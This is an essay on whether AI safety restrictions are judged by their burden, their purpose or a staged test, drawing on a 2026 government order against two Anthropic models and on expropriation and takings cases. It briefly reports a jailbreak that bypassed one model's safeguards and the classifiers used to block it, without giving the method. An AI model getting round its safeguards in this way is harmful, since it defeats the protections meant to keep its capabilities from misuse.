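# Judging AI safety restrictions by their effects or by their purpose

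## Restrictions on AI and the three ways of judging them

An AI safety restriction limits what an AI system can do, who may use it, or what they may use it for. Governments impose some restrictions and developers impose others. A person can judge whether a restriction is justified by its burden, meaning the lost value, lost use or added expense for those it binds. They can instead judge it by its purpose, or apply a staged test, which is a fixed series of questions that starts with the purpose and ends with the burden. Courts and arbitrators have argued over the same choice for about a century, chiefly in disputes about when a regulation burdens an owner so heavily that the state has to pay compensation.

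### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company understood that officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get round its safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check anyone's nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

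Suppose three people accept all of that. The first looks at the harm the restriction caused. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes tools for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, told a court that losing Fable 5 had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, as quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Every other customer lost the model too, and for this person that is nearly enough to decide the question.

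The second person wants to know what the order was for. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the administration feared hostile actors could bypass the models' guardrails. If that was the real reason and officials would have treated any other developer the same way, the second person accepts the order and its drawbacks.

The third person asks in turn whether the aim was genuine, whether a ban on foreigners served it, whether something narrower would have worked, and whether the remaining harm was justified. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A narrower fix was therefore possible, though perhaps not on the evening of 12 June.

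In the real dispute, the two sides also disagreed about the facts, and Rozenshtein (2026) gives both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had found a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models could find. Better evidence might settle that disagreement, but it would not settle the one among the three people, because they disagree about which facts are relevant.

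### Three kinds of restriction

Capability removal makes a model unable to do something. A developer might leave papers on making viruses more dangerous out of the training data, so that the model never learns the methods, or try to erase the knowledge after training.

An access limit is a rule about who may use a model or one of its features. Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. The next version, Mythos 5.1, went only to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The Commerce order was also an access limit, based on nationality.

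A usage ban forbids certain uses of a model but leaves the model capable of them. For example, the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that Anthropic's contracts bar customers from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

It is easy to mistake a usage ban for capability removal. Fable 5 turns down many requests about cybersecurity, but the ability is still there, which is why officials worried about a jailbreak. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model and differ mostly in a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch the conversation, block suspect requests and pass them to an older model. These classifiers are better understood as a way to enforce a usage ban. The distinction also affects how burdensome a restriction is, because a developer can widen access or relax a filter in a day, whereas a model that never learned something may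 need expensive retraining.

### Who restricts whom

In the June order, a state restricted a developer. Developers also restrict their users through contract terms, and those users sometimes include states. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", as Bove reported.

Other cases fall in between. In late June 2026 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the Trump administration had approved. It did so at the administration's request, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), and said publicly that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. An executive order earlier that month had described developers' part in government vetting as voluntary. But OpenAI agreed two weeks after its chief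 rival had received a compulsory order, so it is hard to say whether the restriction was OpenAI's or the government's.

The legal doctrines govern only what states do. Rammila (2026), in *Indirect expropriation and the “police powers” problem of international investment arbitration*, explains that an owner who claims that a state has taken property must show that the state used its public authority. In *Siemens v Argentina* the arbitrators required conduct that rested on the state's "superior governmental power". A government that merely performs a contract badly does not meet that condition. A company has no such power, so Anthropic does not expropriate anything when it closes an account or refuses a request, though the customer may have a complaint under the contract.

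One can still ask what burden a company's restriction imposes and what purpose it serves. Anthropic addresses both when it explains that it sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. But the analogy with state restrictions is weaker in some respects than in others. A company may act for profit and has no general duty to serve the public, so a legal test based on public purpose suits it poorly. Users also accept a developer's terms and can leave, while nobody can opt out of an export control. This second difference is smaller when one model is well ahead of the rest. Legion argued that AI advances so fast that a company can never recover the ground it loses while a model is unavailable. If so, a customer cut off by a developer may be little better off than one cut off by a state.

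### Property, expropriation and investment treaties

Lawyers use "property" for rights as well as things. Investment treaties typically protect land, goods, shares, intellectual property, contractual rights, licences and permits. An AI developer's software and customer contracts could plausibly qualify. Owners can recover damages only for losing rights they held before the state acted.

Expropriation is the taking of property by a state. It is direct when the state takes the title, as when it nationalises a mine, and indirect when the owner keeps the title but the state's action destroys most of the property's value or use. In United States constitutional law, the counterpart of indirect expropriation is the regulatory taking, which is based on the Fifth Amendment's rule that private property shall not "be taken for public use without just compensation". Compensation under a treaty is usually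 the market value of what the owner lost.

An investment treaty is an agreement in which states promise to protect each other's investors. Bonnitcha (2008), in *The implications of the structure of the regulatory expropriation enquiry*, points out that almost all such treaties between two states let the investor bring a claim directly against the host state. Arbitrators decide the claim. No court hears an appeal from their award, and national courts can review it only on very narrow grounds.

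Technology companies have not used these treaties much so far, but the British Institute of International and Comparative Law's *Technology-based disputes and investment treaty arbitration* predicts more claims as states regulate data, AI and online platforms. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* reports that the Chinese company Hikvision has threatened Canada with a treaty claim over a national security order, and that investors in the online retailer Coupang have filed notices of dispute against South Korea. These treaties protect foreign investors, so Anthropic and Legion, which are American companies, would have to use American law if either wanted payment from the United States for the June order.

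Bonnitcha divides the law of expropriation into three questions: which rights count as property, whether a government act has expropriated them, and how much the state owes if it has. Modern treaties are fairly clear on the first and third questions but give little guidance on the second, where nearly all the argument about purpose and burden takes place.

### May the measure stand, and must someone be paid?

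People often confuse these two questions. Legion's lawsuit is about the first. The company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued that the order went beyond the statutes governing export controls and emergency economic powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

The legality of the Fable order depends heavily on what counts as an "export". Under American law, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is exporting it. But the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the responsible bureau said in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the reply, not the model's code or its weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. If a court found no release, the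 order would lose much of its legal basis, regardless of how dangerous the model was or how much money Legion had lost.

A claim for expropriation works differently, because international law allows states to take property. A taking is lawful if it serves a public purpose, does not discriminate, follows a fair procedure and comes with compensation, so a state must pay even when it has done nothing wrong. Rammila cites the *Factory at Chorzów* judgment of 1928, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state owes the "just price" for a lawful expropriation and full reparation for an unlawful one. Full reparation means restoring the earlier situation or paying the equivalent, including for losses that the price alone would not cover.

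Whether a government acted lawfully is therefore a separate question from whether it expropriated property. A government that builds a road through someone's house may act within its powers and still owe the owner the value of the house. If an official exceeds those powers by imposing a trivial fee, the act is unlawful but is not an expropriation.

Part of the confusion arises because purpose can matter at two points. A public purpose is one of the conditions for a lawful expropriation, but some tribunals also consider purpose earlier, when they decide whether there has been an expropriation at all. The legal scholar Christoph Schreuer objected that this makes the later condition pointless, since only measures with a bad purpose would be left to test. Bonnitcha answers that this would follow only if a good purpose excused every measure, including outright seizure. The tribunals that consider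 purpose early have not gone that far. They use it to decide which regulations count as expropriation, and a state that seizes a factory must still pay for it, even if its purpose is good.

### Bonnitcha's classification

Bonnitcha sorts the ways of deciding whether a regulation is an expropriation into three structures.

In the effects structure, a tribunal looks only at what the measure did to the property. It may assess the loss of value, ask which ownership rights remain, or check whether someone else has acquired them. This structure includes the sole effects doctrine, under which whether a measure is an expropriation depends only on how severe the burden is. If the burden is severe enough, the state must pay, however good its reasons were.

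In the exception structure, a tribunal looks only at the character of the measure and exempts any measure that qualifies. The main example is the police powers doctrine, named for a state's general power to protect health, safety and public order. Under that doctrine, regulation for the public welfare is not an expropriation if the state adopts it in good faith and without discrimination. The owner then bears the whole loss, however large.

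In the balancing structure, a tribunal considers both the effect and the character of the measure and needs a rule for weighing one against the other. Proportionality, the best-known staged test, is one such rule.

Many international lawyers use only two categories, purpose and effects. Bonnitcha thinks this is too crude, for two reasons. First, "purpose" ends up covering everything that is not an effect, although tribunals also examine the form of a measure and how officials applied it. Second, the category doesn't distinguish a purpose that ends the inquiry from one that is only weighed against other considerations. The June order illustrates the first problem. R Street Institute complained that the government had applied export controls selectively to a company it disfavoured, without published criteria. Someone could fully support the aim of stopping cyberattacks and still agree with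 that complaint.

Bonnitcha found no agreed structure in the arbitral decisions. Of the six approaches they contained, two looked only at effects, one used an exception and three used different kinds of balancing. To see whether the choice between them mattered in practice, Bonnitcha applied them to a simplified version of *Piero Foresti v South Africa*, a claim by Italian mining companies. A South African law had replaced the companies' permanent mineral rights with temporary ones. To keep mining, they had to convert the temporary rights into a new kind of right, which required a plan to bring ownership by historically disadvantaged South Africans to 26% by 2014. Holders of unused rights had one year to convert them and then had to start prospecting.

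If lost economic value is the only test, the law expropriated the unused rights, because most of their worth lay in the freedom to mine later. It also expropriated the working mines that made little money, since the new costs could ruin them. The highly profitable mines could absorb those costs, so their owners would get no compensation. A tribunal that used the exception structure would have started from the law's aim of redressing past discrimination, and would not have considered the profits of any particular mine. Bonnitcha accepts that the government pursued that aim in good faith.

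## Judging a restriction only by the burden it imposes

To apply the sole effects doctrine, a tribunal identifies the asset, chooses the whole against which to measure the loss, compares the owner's position before and after, and asks whether the loss is substantial and lasting. It ignores the reason for the measure. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the inputs, because the calculation itself is simple.

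### From asset to loss

An owner first has to show that what it lost was property. Besides software and contracts, AI companies have claimed trade secrets as property in American courts. A strong market position is harder to claim as property. As Yannaca-Small (2004) explains in *"Indirect Expropriation" and the "Right to Regulate" in International Investment Law*, the Permanent Court of International Justice held in the *Oscar Chinn* case of 1934 that having customers did not give a trader a vested right, because favourable business conditions change. In 2000, however, the arbitrators in *Pope & Talbot v Canada* accepted that a lumber company's access to the American market was a property interest. A developer that lost signed contracts during a suspension would have a stronger claim than one that lost only its lead over its rivals.

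The arbitrators then compare either value or control. If they compare value, the formula is:

fraction lost = 1 − (value after ÷ value before)

A restriction that reduces a licence's value from $40 million to $10 million costs the owner 75% of that value. The burden can also be measured by loss of control, which depends on whether the owner still runs the business, appoints its managers and collects its dividends.

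Bonnitcha describes disputes in which it mattered whether the burden was measured by the investor's legal rights or by the value of its investment. In *CME v Czech Republic*, new broadcasting rules left a Dutch investor's legal rights unchanged but let its local partner change the terms of their relationship. The arbitrators found an expropriation because the investment had lost its commercial value. In *Biwater v Tanzania*, the arbitrators found that Tanzania had extinguished a water company's rights under a concession, but they set the compensation at zero because the company had lost no money.

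Neither comparison has a fixed cut-off. Yannaca-Small finds broad agreement that the interference must be substantial, and notes that tribunals have often refused compensation unless the owner lost most or nearly all of the property's value. The loss must also last. In the *Tippetts* case, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which heard American companies' claims after the Iranian revolution, looked for a deprivation that was "not merely ephemeral". A claim over the June order against Fable 5 would probably fail this test, because customers lost all use of the model for only eighteen days. To succeed, the claim would need to show that those days had destroyed something permanently.

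### The denominator problem

Suppose a developer is worth $100 million. Its security division accounts for $20 million of that, including $10 million from a tool for finding software flaws. A usage ban cuts the tool's value to $0.5 million and affects nothing else.

| Whole against which the loss is measured | Value before | Value after | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | $10m | $0.5m | 95% |
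| The security division | $20m | $10.5m | 47.5% |
| The whole developer | $100m | $90.5m | 9.5% |

The owner has lost $9.5 million in every row, but the fraction lost depends on which value before the measure is used as the denominator. Lawyers call this the denominator problem. The ban looks like an expropriation when the loss is compared with the value of the tool, and like an ordinary cost of doing business when it is compared with the value of the company.

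Most investment tribunals measure a loss against the whole investment, though a few have accepted that a state can expropriate part of one. Rammila calls the majority approach the unity of investments doctrine. Arbitrators treat the parts of an investment as one economic unit, which makes it hard to claim that a state has expropriated only one of them. In *Feldman v Mexico*, which Yannaca-Small discusses, Mexico allegedly denied tax refunds to an American's trading company and so shut it out of exporting cigarettes. The arbitrators found no expropriation because the owner still controlled the company and could pursue other lines of business. The loss would have been close to total if they had measured it against the cigarette exports alone.

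Judging a restriction only by its burden makes the result depend on how a business is organised. A company whose only product is a security model has a much better claim than a large technology group that sells an identical one. The group could put its model in a separate subsidiary and hope a tribunal would treat the subsidiary as the whole business. That might not work, since the unity doctrine, according to Rammila, puts economic reality above legal form.

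### How arbitrators have applied the test

The most cited authority for ignoring purpose is *Compañía del Desarrollo de Santa Elena, S.A. v. Republic of Costa Rica* (2000), a case at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank body that administers many arbitrations between foreign investors and states. In 1970 a company with mostly American shareholders bought a stretch of Costa Rica's Pacific coast for about $395,000 to build a resort. On 5 May 1978 the government decreed the land's expropriation to enlarge a national park that was too small to sustain its pumas and jaguars. The company accepted the expropriation but wanted $6.4 million for the land, and Costa Rica offered $1.9 million. The dispute went on for nearly two decades, until the United States held up a $175 million development loan and Costa Rica agreed to arbitration.

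The arbitrators held that the environmental purpose affected neither the character of the taking nor the amount due, "no matter how laudable and beneficial to society as a whole" such measures might be. They did not analyse Costa Rica's evidence that international law obliged it to protect the site. They dated the loss from when the owner lost normal control of the property. They chose the day of the decree because, although the company stayed in possession, it could no longer build the resort or sell the land for a significant sum. They valued the land at $4.15 million and awarded $16 million, so almost three-quarters of the award was interest.

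The *Santa Elena* case, which Rammila presents as a leading example of the sole effects doctrine, is weaker support for it than its reputation suggests. Both sides agreed that Costa Rica had expropriated the land, so the arbitrators had to decide only when the expropriation happened and how much Costa Rica owed. Their decision does not establish that a state must also pay when it only restricts what an owner may do.

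In the ICSID case *Metalclad Corporation v. United Mexican States* (2000), the owner kept legal title to its property. Metalclad, an American company, bought a Mexican firm in 1993 to build a hazardous-waste landfill in the municipality of Guadalcázar. The federal government had granted construction and operating permits, and its officials assured Metalclad that it needed nothing more. In October 1994 the municipality stopped the work because Metalclad had no municipal permit. Metalclad applied for one, resumed building and finished in March 1995, but demonstrators blocked the opening, and in December the municipality refused the permit. In September 1997, three days before leaving office, the state governor declared a reserve for rare cacti that included the site.

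Metalclad brought a claim under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). The arbitrators defined expropriation to include "covert or incidental interference with the use of property" that deprives the owner of all or a significant part of its use or expected benefit. Bonnitcha points out that this definition treats the side effect of an honest regulation the same way as a disguised seizure. The arbitrators awarded about $16.7 million, based on what Metalclad had spent, and refused to estimate future profits for a landfill that had never operated.

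Only part of the decision rests purely on effects. For the refused permit, the arbitrators also relied on the federal assurances and on their view that the municipality had no authority to refuse it for environmental reasons. For the cactus reserve, they held that the decree barred the landfill forever and saw no need to consider the governor's motives. Vancouver was the arbitration's legal seat, so Mexico challenged the award in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. The judge set aside the finding about the permit but let the one about the reserve stand, while remarking that the arbitrators' definition of expropriation was broad enough to cover legitimate rezoning. Mexico's liability for expropriation therefore rested on the effects test alone.

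*Pope & Talbot v Canada* shows how much an owner must lose before a restriction counts as taking its property. To carry out a 1996 agreement with the United States, Canada introduced controls on softwood lumber exports from four provinces, and an American company with a subsidiary in British Columbia received a quota. Its profits fell, but it went on exporting and kept full control of its business. The arbitrators found that Canada had not taken its property. According to DFAIT's *Dispute Settlement* (2001), a summary by Canada's foreign ministry, they also rejected the argument that NAFTA's phrase "tantamount to expropriation" made the concept broader than it is in general international law. But they refused to exempt all regulation, because a blanket exception would leave a "gaping loophole". Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* page records that the company later won about $527,000 on a different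 ground, that Canada had breached NAFTA's rule on fair treatment.

In *Siemens v Argentina* (2007), the arbitrators relied heavily on the wording of the treaty. Argentina had invited bids in 1996 for a system to handle immigration control, identity cards and elections. Quimbee's *Siemens A.G. v. Argentine Republic*, a case brief, says that a company Siemens created for the project won the contract and would receive no payment until the system was operating. A later government halted the project and cancelled the contract by decree in 2001. The treaty covered measures whose effects were equivalent to expropriation, and the arbitrators, quoted by Rammila, observed that it "does not refer to the intent of the State to expropriate". They considered purpose only afterwards, when deciding whether the expropriation was lawful.

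The tribunal ordered Argentina to pay $208,440,540, according to Gomez-Palacio (2007) in *Siemens A.G. v. The Argentine Republic*. Argentina requested a revision of the award in July 2008, according to the chronology in IISD's *Siemens v. Argentina* (2011), after evidence emerged that Siemens had bribed officials to get the contract. Siemens gave up the award the following year without having collected it. Comparing the company's position before and after the decree would have given the same result whether or not it had paid bribes.

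### Pennsylvania Coal, Lucas and total loss

American courts had faced the problem much earlier. In 1878 the Pennsylvania Coal Company sold the surface of a plot but kept the right to mine beneath it, and the buyer accepted the risk that the ground would sink. In 1921 Pennsylvania banned mining that would cause houses to subside. The Mahons, who by then owned the house on the plot, sued to stop the company from mining under it.

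In *Pennsylvania Coal v Mahon* (1922), the Supreme Court sided with the company. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that a government could hardly function if it had to pay for every law that lowered property values. But he wrote that "if regulation goes too far it will be recognized as a taking", and that making the coal commercially impracticable to mine was nearly the same as destroying it. Holmes treated the size of the loss as one consideration, so this was not a pure effects test. He also noted that the case concerned a single private house and that the company could protect its occupants by giving them notice.

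Justice Louis Brandeis dissented. He thought that a restriction protecting the public from danger was not a taking, and that the Court should compare the coal left in the ground with the value of the company's whole property. The Court came closer to his approach in *Keystone Bituminous Coal v DeBenedictis* (1987), which concerned a similar Pennsylvania law. The mining companies had to leave 27 million tons of coal in place. They lost all of that coal, but it was less than 2% of the coal in their mines, and the Court upheld the law.

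*Lucas v South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) is the closest thing in American law to a sole effects rule. David Lucas paid $975,000 in 1986 for two beachfront lots on which he planned to build houses. Two years later South Carolina banned new houses on that part of the coast to protect the beach, and the trial court found that the lots had become worthless. The state's highest court refused compensation because the law aimed to prevent serious public harm. The US Supreme Court reversed, holding that if a regulation removes all economically beneficial use of land, the state must pay, whatever public interest it cites. The only exception is for uses that the state's existing property and nuisance law already prohibits.

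Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that, under the rule, an owner who loses 95% of the land's value gets nothing, while one who loses 100% gets the full value. An owner with a partial loss can still rely on the multi-factor test from *Penn Central* (1978), but without the certainty that Lucas had. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners around Lake Tahoe argued that a 32-month halt to building was a total loss because it had taken everything they owned for those 32 months. The Court rejected the argument because it measured the halt against the full life of the property.

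An AI developer would get little help from *Lucas*, because Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion distinguished land from personal property. He reasoned that because states have long regulated commerce closely, owners of goods ought to know that a new rule might make their goods worthless. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to a model that a developer holds in order to sell access.

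### When developers agree on a limit

In competition law, too, a good purpose does not excuse a harmful measure, but there the rule applies to agreements between private parties. The National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbade members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The US government sued under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The society replied that engineers who competed on price would skimp on design work, producing structures that endangered the public.

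In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether price competition among engineers was too dangerous, and left that question to Congress. Judges applying the Sherman Act ask whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and the Court allowed no defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

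The comparison with the sole effects doctrine is imperfect. The burden that counts here is harm to competition, and judges will consider a justification that concerns competition, such as better information for buyers. The consequences also differ, because Costa Rica kept its park and paid for it, while the engineers lost their rule.

If three AI developers agreed not to sell any model above a certain level of hacking ability for two years, they would probably explain that rivalry pushes each of them to release models too early. This closely resembles the engineers' argument, and a court that followed the 1978 decision would not weigh the attacks prevented against the sales lost. The developers would have a stronger legal position if they agreed only on a common way of testing models and left each company free to decide what to sell. Anthropic's decision to give Mythos 5 only to trusted partners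 is different because a company acting alone has made no agreement with a competitor.

Informal approval from officials would not necessarily protect developers who agree to stop together. In *United States v Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies gained no immunity for fixing prices even if government employees had known of the scheme and tacitly approved it. Developers would be much safer with a statute.

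### Who should bear the cost

Investors who defend the sole effects doctrine usually begin with the text of the treaties. Yannaca-Small notes that British treaties cover measures "having effect equivalent to nationalisation or expropriation", and that French ones also refer to a measure's effect. An arbitrator who exempts measures with a good purpose adds something the two governments left out. But some Swedish treaties cover measures of the same nature or the same effect as expropriation, which gives arbitrators a reason to consider the kind of measure. Even the British wording leaves open when an effect is equivalent to expropriation.

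Past decisions don't settle the matter either. The arbitrators in *Santa Elena* quoted the *Tippetts* decision to support the view that a government's intent matters less than the effects of its actions. In *Tippetts* and similar cases, though, the Iranian government had put its own managers in charge of American businesses and the owners had fled the country. Bonnitcha considers these cases weak authority for disputes that involve only regulation. The sole effects doctrine is a reasonable reading of many treaties, but neither their wording nor the Iranian cases require it.

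A better argument for the test is that officials can't easily get around it by disguising their motives. Nikièma (2012), in *Indirect Expropriation*, warns that a state may hide an intention to harm an investor behind a measure that looks legitimate. Officials can write what they like in a preamble, but they have much less control over what an order does to a company's accounts. Under the sole effects doctrine, the tribunal in *Metalclad* didn't have to decide whether the governor really wanted to protect cacti. The drawback is that Mexico would have owed just as much if the governor had been sincere. The test also works against a disguised motive only when the burden is severe, so an official can still harass a developer with a series of small requirements that don't add up to a substantial loss.

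The remaining argument is about fairness. The international lawyer Rosalyn Higgins, whom Yannaca-Small cites, asked who should pay for serving the public interest: society as a whole, or the person who happens to own the affected property. If one company has to withdraw a product to make everyone safer, there is a good case for sharing the cost through taxes. The case is weaker if the product itself was the danger. Few people would want to pay a factory to stop poisoning a river, and a developer who expects full compensation for a banned model has less reason to check beforehand whether it is too dangerous to sell.

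Compensation is also harder to fund for a restriction than for a seizure. A state that nationalises a mine gains the mine, but when it restricts a mine or a model, the owner's loss may bring the treasury nothing. Yannaca-Small takes this distinction from the French lawyer Yves Nouvel. Nikièma adds that the states that most need to change their laws are often the least able to pay. Argentina faced more than 40 ICSID cases after its emergency measures in the 2001 financial crisis. Nikièma fears that some governments will not regulate at all if they expect a large claim.

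It is difficult to establish how often that happens. Canada banned imports of the petrol additive MMT on health grounds, and the American manufacturer, Ethyl Corporation, brought a NAFTA claim. In 1998 Canada withdrew the ban and paid Ethyl about $13 million. The treaty claim was not the only pressure, because a Canadian panel on internal trade had ruled against the ban shortly before, though critics of investment treaties often cite the case as proof. South Carolina's experience after *Lucas* is more telling. The state paid more than $1.5 million to settle the case and acquire the two lots, then sold them for building. The sale could mean that officials placed little value on an empty beach once they had to pay for it, or that they could not afford to protect it.

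AI makes this problem worse because the same capability can make a model both valuable and dangerous. A model that quickly finds serious software flaws is very valuable to companies that want to repair them and to criminals who want to exploit them. Under the sole effects doctrine, the government would owe the most compensation for restricting the models it had the most reason to restrict.

Under the doctrine, people with moderate losses get nothing. An access limit that costs each of ten thousand businesses a tenth of its income does a great deal of damage in total, but no single business has suffered a substantial deprivation. The businesses would still get nothing if the limit served no purpose, or if a much narrower one would have worked equally well. The investor in *Pope & Talbot* recovered something only because NAFTA contained a separate rule on fair treatment, which allowed the arbitrators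 to consider how Canadian officials had behaved.

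## Exempting a restriction because of its public purpose

Under the police powers doctrine, a state can restrict dangerous things without compensating their owners, as long as the restriction meets a few conditions. A government that bans a $40 million model because criminals use it to break into hospital computers would then owe the developer nothing, even if the ban made the model worthless.

### The conditions

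Tribunals word the conditions differently, but most versions resemble the one in *Methanex v United States* (2005), which Pellet quotes in full in *Police Powers or the State's Right to Regulate*.

The measure has to serve a public purpose. Protecting health or public safety is usually enough, but Ranjan and Anand (2016) point out in *Determination of Indirect Expropriation and Doctrine of Police Power* that there is no agreed list of such purposes. Ideas of public morality vary between countries, and some writers would limit the doctrine to taxation, forfeiture for crime and public order. A rule against selling models that help people build biological weapons would easily qualify, but a rule meant to keep domestic AI companies ahead of foreign ones might not.

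The government must also act in good faith, which means its stated purpose must be its real one. In *ADC v Hungary* (2006), which Rammila discusses, the arbitrators held that a state can't create a public interest merely by mentioning one.

The measure must not discriminate, so the government has to treat similar owners alike unless it has an objective reason not to. A ban on models above a certain level of hacking ability could affect only one company without discriminating against it, if no other company had such a model.

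Due process requires valid reasons, an open procedure, timely notice to the investor, and a chance to challenge the measure before a court or another independent body.

Finally, the government must not have specifically promised the investor, before it invested, that it would refrain from such regulation. Metalclad had federal assurances about its permits, so it might also have won under the *Methanex* rule.

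None of these conditions concerns the size of the loss. In *European Media Ventures v Czech Republic* (2009), the arbitrators said that when an investor's contracts depend on how regulators use their powers, the investor has no claim for expropriation merely because the regulators decide against it, "even if the consequence is that his business is ruined".

### American origins

The doctrine comes from United States constitutional law. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877. Three years later the state's voters approved a ban on making or selling alcohol, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. Mugler kept brewing, and the state prosecuted him. The property was worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for any other use, so the ban destroyed at least three-quarters of its value.

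In *Mugler v Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court upheld Mugler's convictions and held that the state owed him no compensation. Justice John Marshall Harlan reasoned that forbidding a harmful use, unlike taking land for a public use, leaves the owner in possession and free to use the property in any lawful way. He added that owners hold property on the understanding that they won't use it to injure the community. In *Hadacheck v Sebastian* (1915), the Court applied similar reasoning to a brickmaker whose land fell in value from about $800,000 to $60,000 when Los Angeles banned brickyards in the area.

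American courts later drew back from this position. Brandeis relied on it in his dissent in *Pennsylvania Coal*. In *Lucas*, Scalia objected that one can describe the same law as preventing a harm or providing a benefit. For example, one could say that a ban on beach houses protects the coast from damage, or that it gives the public a nature reserve at the owner's expense. He concluded that courts could not use the description to decide whether the state must pay.

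By then the older idea had entered international law. In 1987 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published a summary of foreign relations law. The summary said that a state is not responsible for losses from good-faith, non-discriminatory regulation of a kind "commonly accepted as within the police power of states". Pellet thinks this passage probably explains why the doctrine is popular with arbitrators.

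### Methanex and Saluka

California banned the petrol additive MTBE because it was contaminating drinking water. Methanex, a Canadian company that made methanol, an ingredient in MTBE, brought a NAFTA claim for about $970 million. The state had acted after a scientific study, public hearings and peer review, and it had never promised Methanex that it would not regulate MTBE. The arbitrators held that the ban was lawful regulation and not an expropriation. Ethyl, by contrast, had obtained a settlement from Canada over the ban on MMT.

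The *Methanex* decision contains the best-known statement of the rule but is not a good test of it. Ranjan and Anand note that the arbitrators did not discuss how severe the company's loss was, and Pellet finds the connection between the general rule and the result unclear.

In *Saluka v Czech Republic* (2006), the arbitrators found no expropriation, although they accepted that the state's actions had the effect of "eviscerating" Saluka's investment. Saluka, a Dutch company in the Japanese financial group Nomura, held about 46% of the shares in IPB, one of the largest Czech banks. In June 2000, while depositors were withdrawing their money, the central bank put IPB under forced administration, and within days the administrator sold the bank's business to a competitor. The arbitrators ruled that this was not expropriation because the central bank had acted within its regulatory powers. They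 admitted that international law did not yet clearly define which regulation requires compensation, and said that arbitrators had to decide case by case.

Saluka still won, because the Czech government had helped other troubled banks but refused comparable help to IPB. This breached the treaty's guarantee of "fair and equitable treatment", which investment treaties usually include to protect investors from arbitrary or inconsistent conduct. A measure that is exempt from the rule on expropriation can therefore still violate other parts of a treaty.

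States sometimes fail the police powers test. In *Burlington v Ecuador* (2012), Ecuador took possession of oilfields whose operators had suspended work, and argued that it had to prevent damage. The arbitrators examined the supposed risk, noted that Ecuadorian law allowed operators to suspend work for up to thirty days, and rejected the argument.

### Philip Morris v Uruguay

In 2008 Uruguay limited tobacco companies to one version of each brand, because many smokers wrongly believed that some versions were less harmful than others. In 2009 it required health warnings to cover 80% of the front and back of every packet. Philip Morris's local subsidiary, Abal, had sold thirteen versions of its six brands and had to withdraw seven, including Marlboro Gold. Abal and two Swiss companies in the Philip Morris group brought a claim under the treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. The case ran from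 February 2010 to July 2016, according to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2018).

The companies argued that owning trademarks gave them a right to use those trademarks. In the ICSID award, the arbitrators accepted that trademarks are property but held that a trademark only lets its owner stop competitors from using it. It does not give the owner a right to use the mark free of regulation. The same is plausibly true of a developer's copyright in its software.

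The arbitrators then rejected the expropriation claim for two reasons. First, the loss was too small. The companies wanted each withdrawn version to count as a separate investment, but the arbitrators measured the loss against Abal's whole business, which the companies admitted had become more profitable since 2011. The arbitrators said this reason alone was enough to reject the claim.

Their second reason was that Uruguay had validly used its police powers. It had acted in good faith to protect health, and the measures were non-discriminatory and proportionate. Proportionality is not on the *Methanex* list, and requiring it brings the doctrine closer to a staged test. Uruguay could not show how much either measure alone had reduced smoking, since both belonged to a larger programme, but the arbitrators were satisfied that the measures "were capable of contributing" to the decline. Elsewhere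 in the award, in a passage that the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016) quotes, they wrote that tribunals should pay "great deference" to governments on public health.

One of the three arbitrators, Born (2016), thought this deference went too far. His *Concurring and Dissenting Opinion* did not dispute the ruling on expropriation but concluded that the rule allowing only one version of each brand breached the promise of fair and equitable treatment. The rule was absent from a draft regulation of 25 July 2008 but appeared without explanation in a draft three days later, which was with the minister by 1 August. When the companies asked for records of the government's deliberations, Uruguay produced six documents, none of which mentioned the rule. No other country had adopted a similar one. Born argued that a government has a weaker claim to deference for its expertise when there is no sign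 that it used that expertise.

The majority replied that good evidence about misleading cigarette brands already existed in 2008, including the tobacco industry's own records. That is a reasonable answer on whether Uruguay had a real problem to solve, but a less convincing one on whether officials had considered this particular solution. Born did not question the police powers doctrine, but his complaint points to a gap in it, because a government can meet every condition on the *Methanex* list without having studied whether its measure will work. A safety agency could, for example, copy a capability threshold from a press article in good faith.

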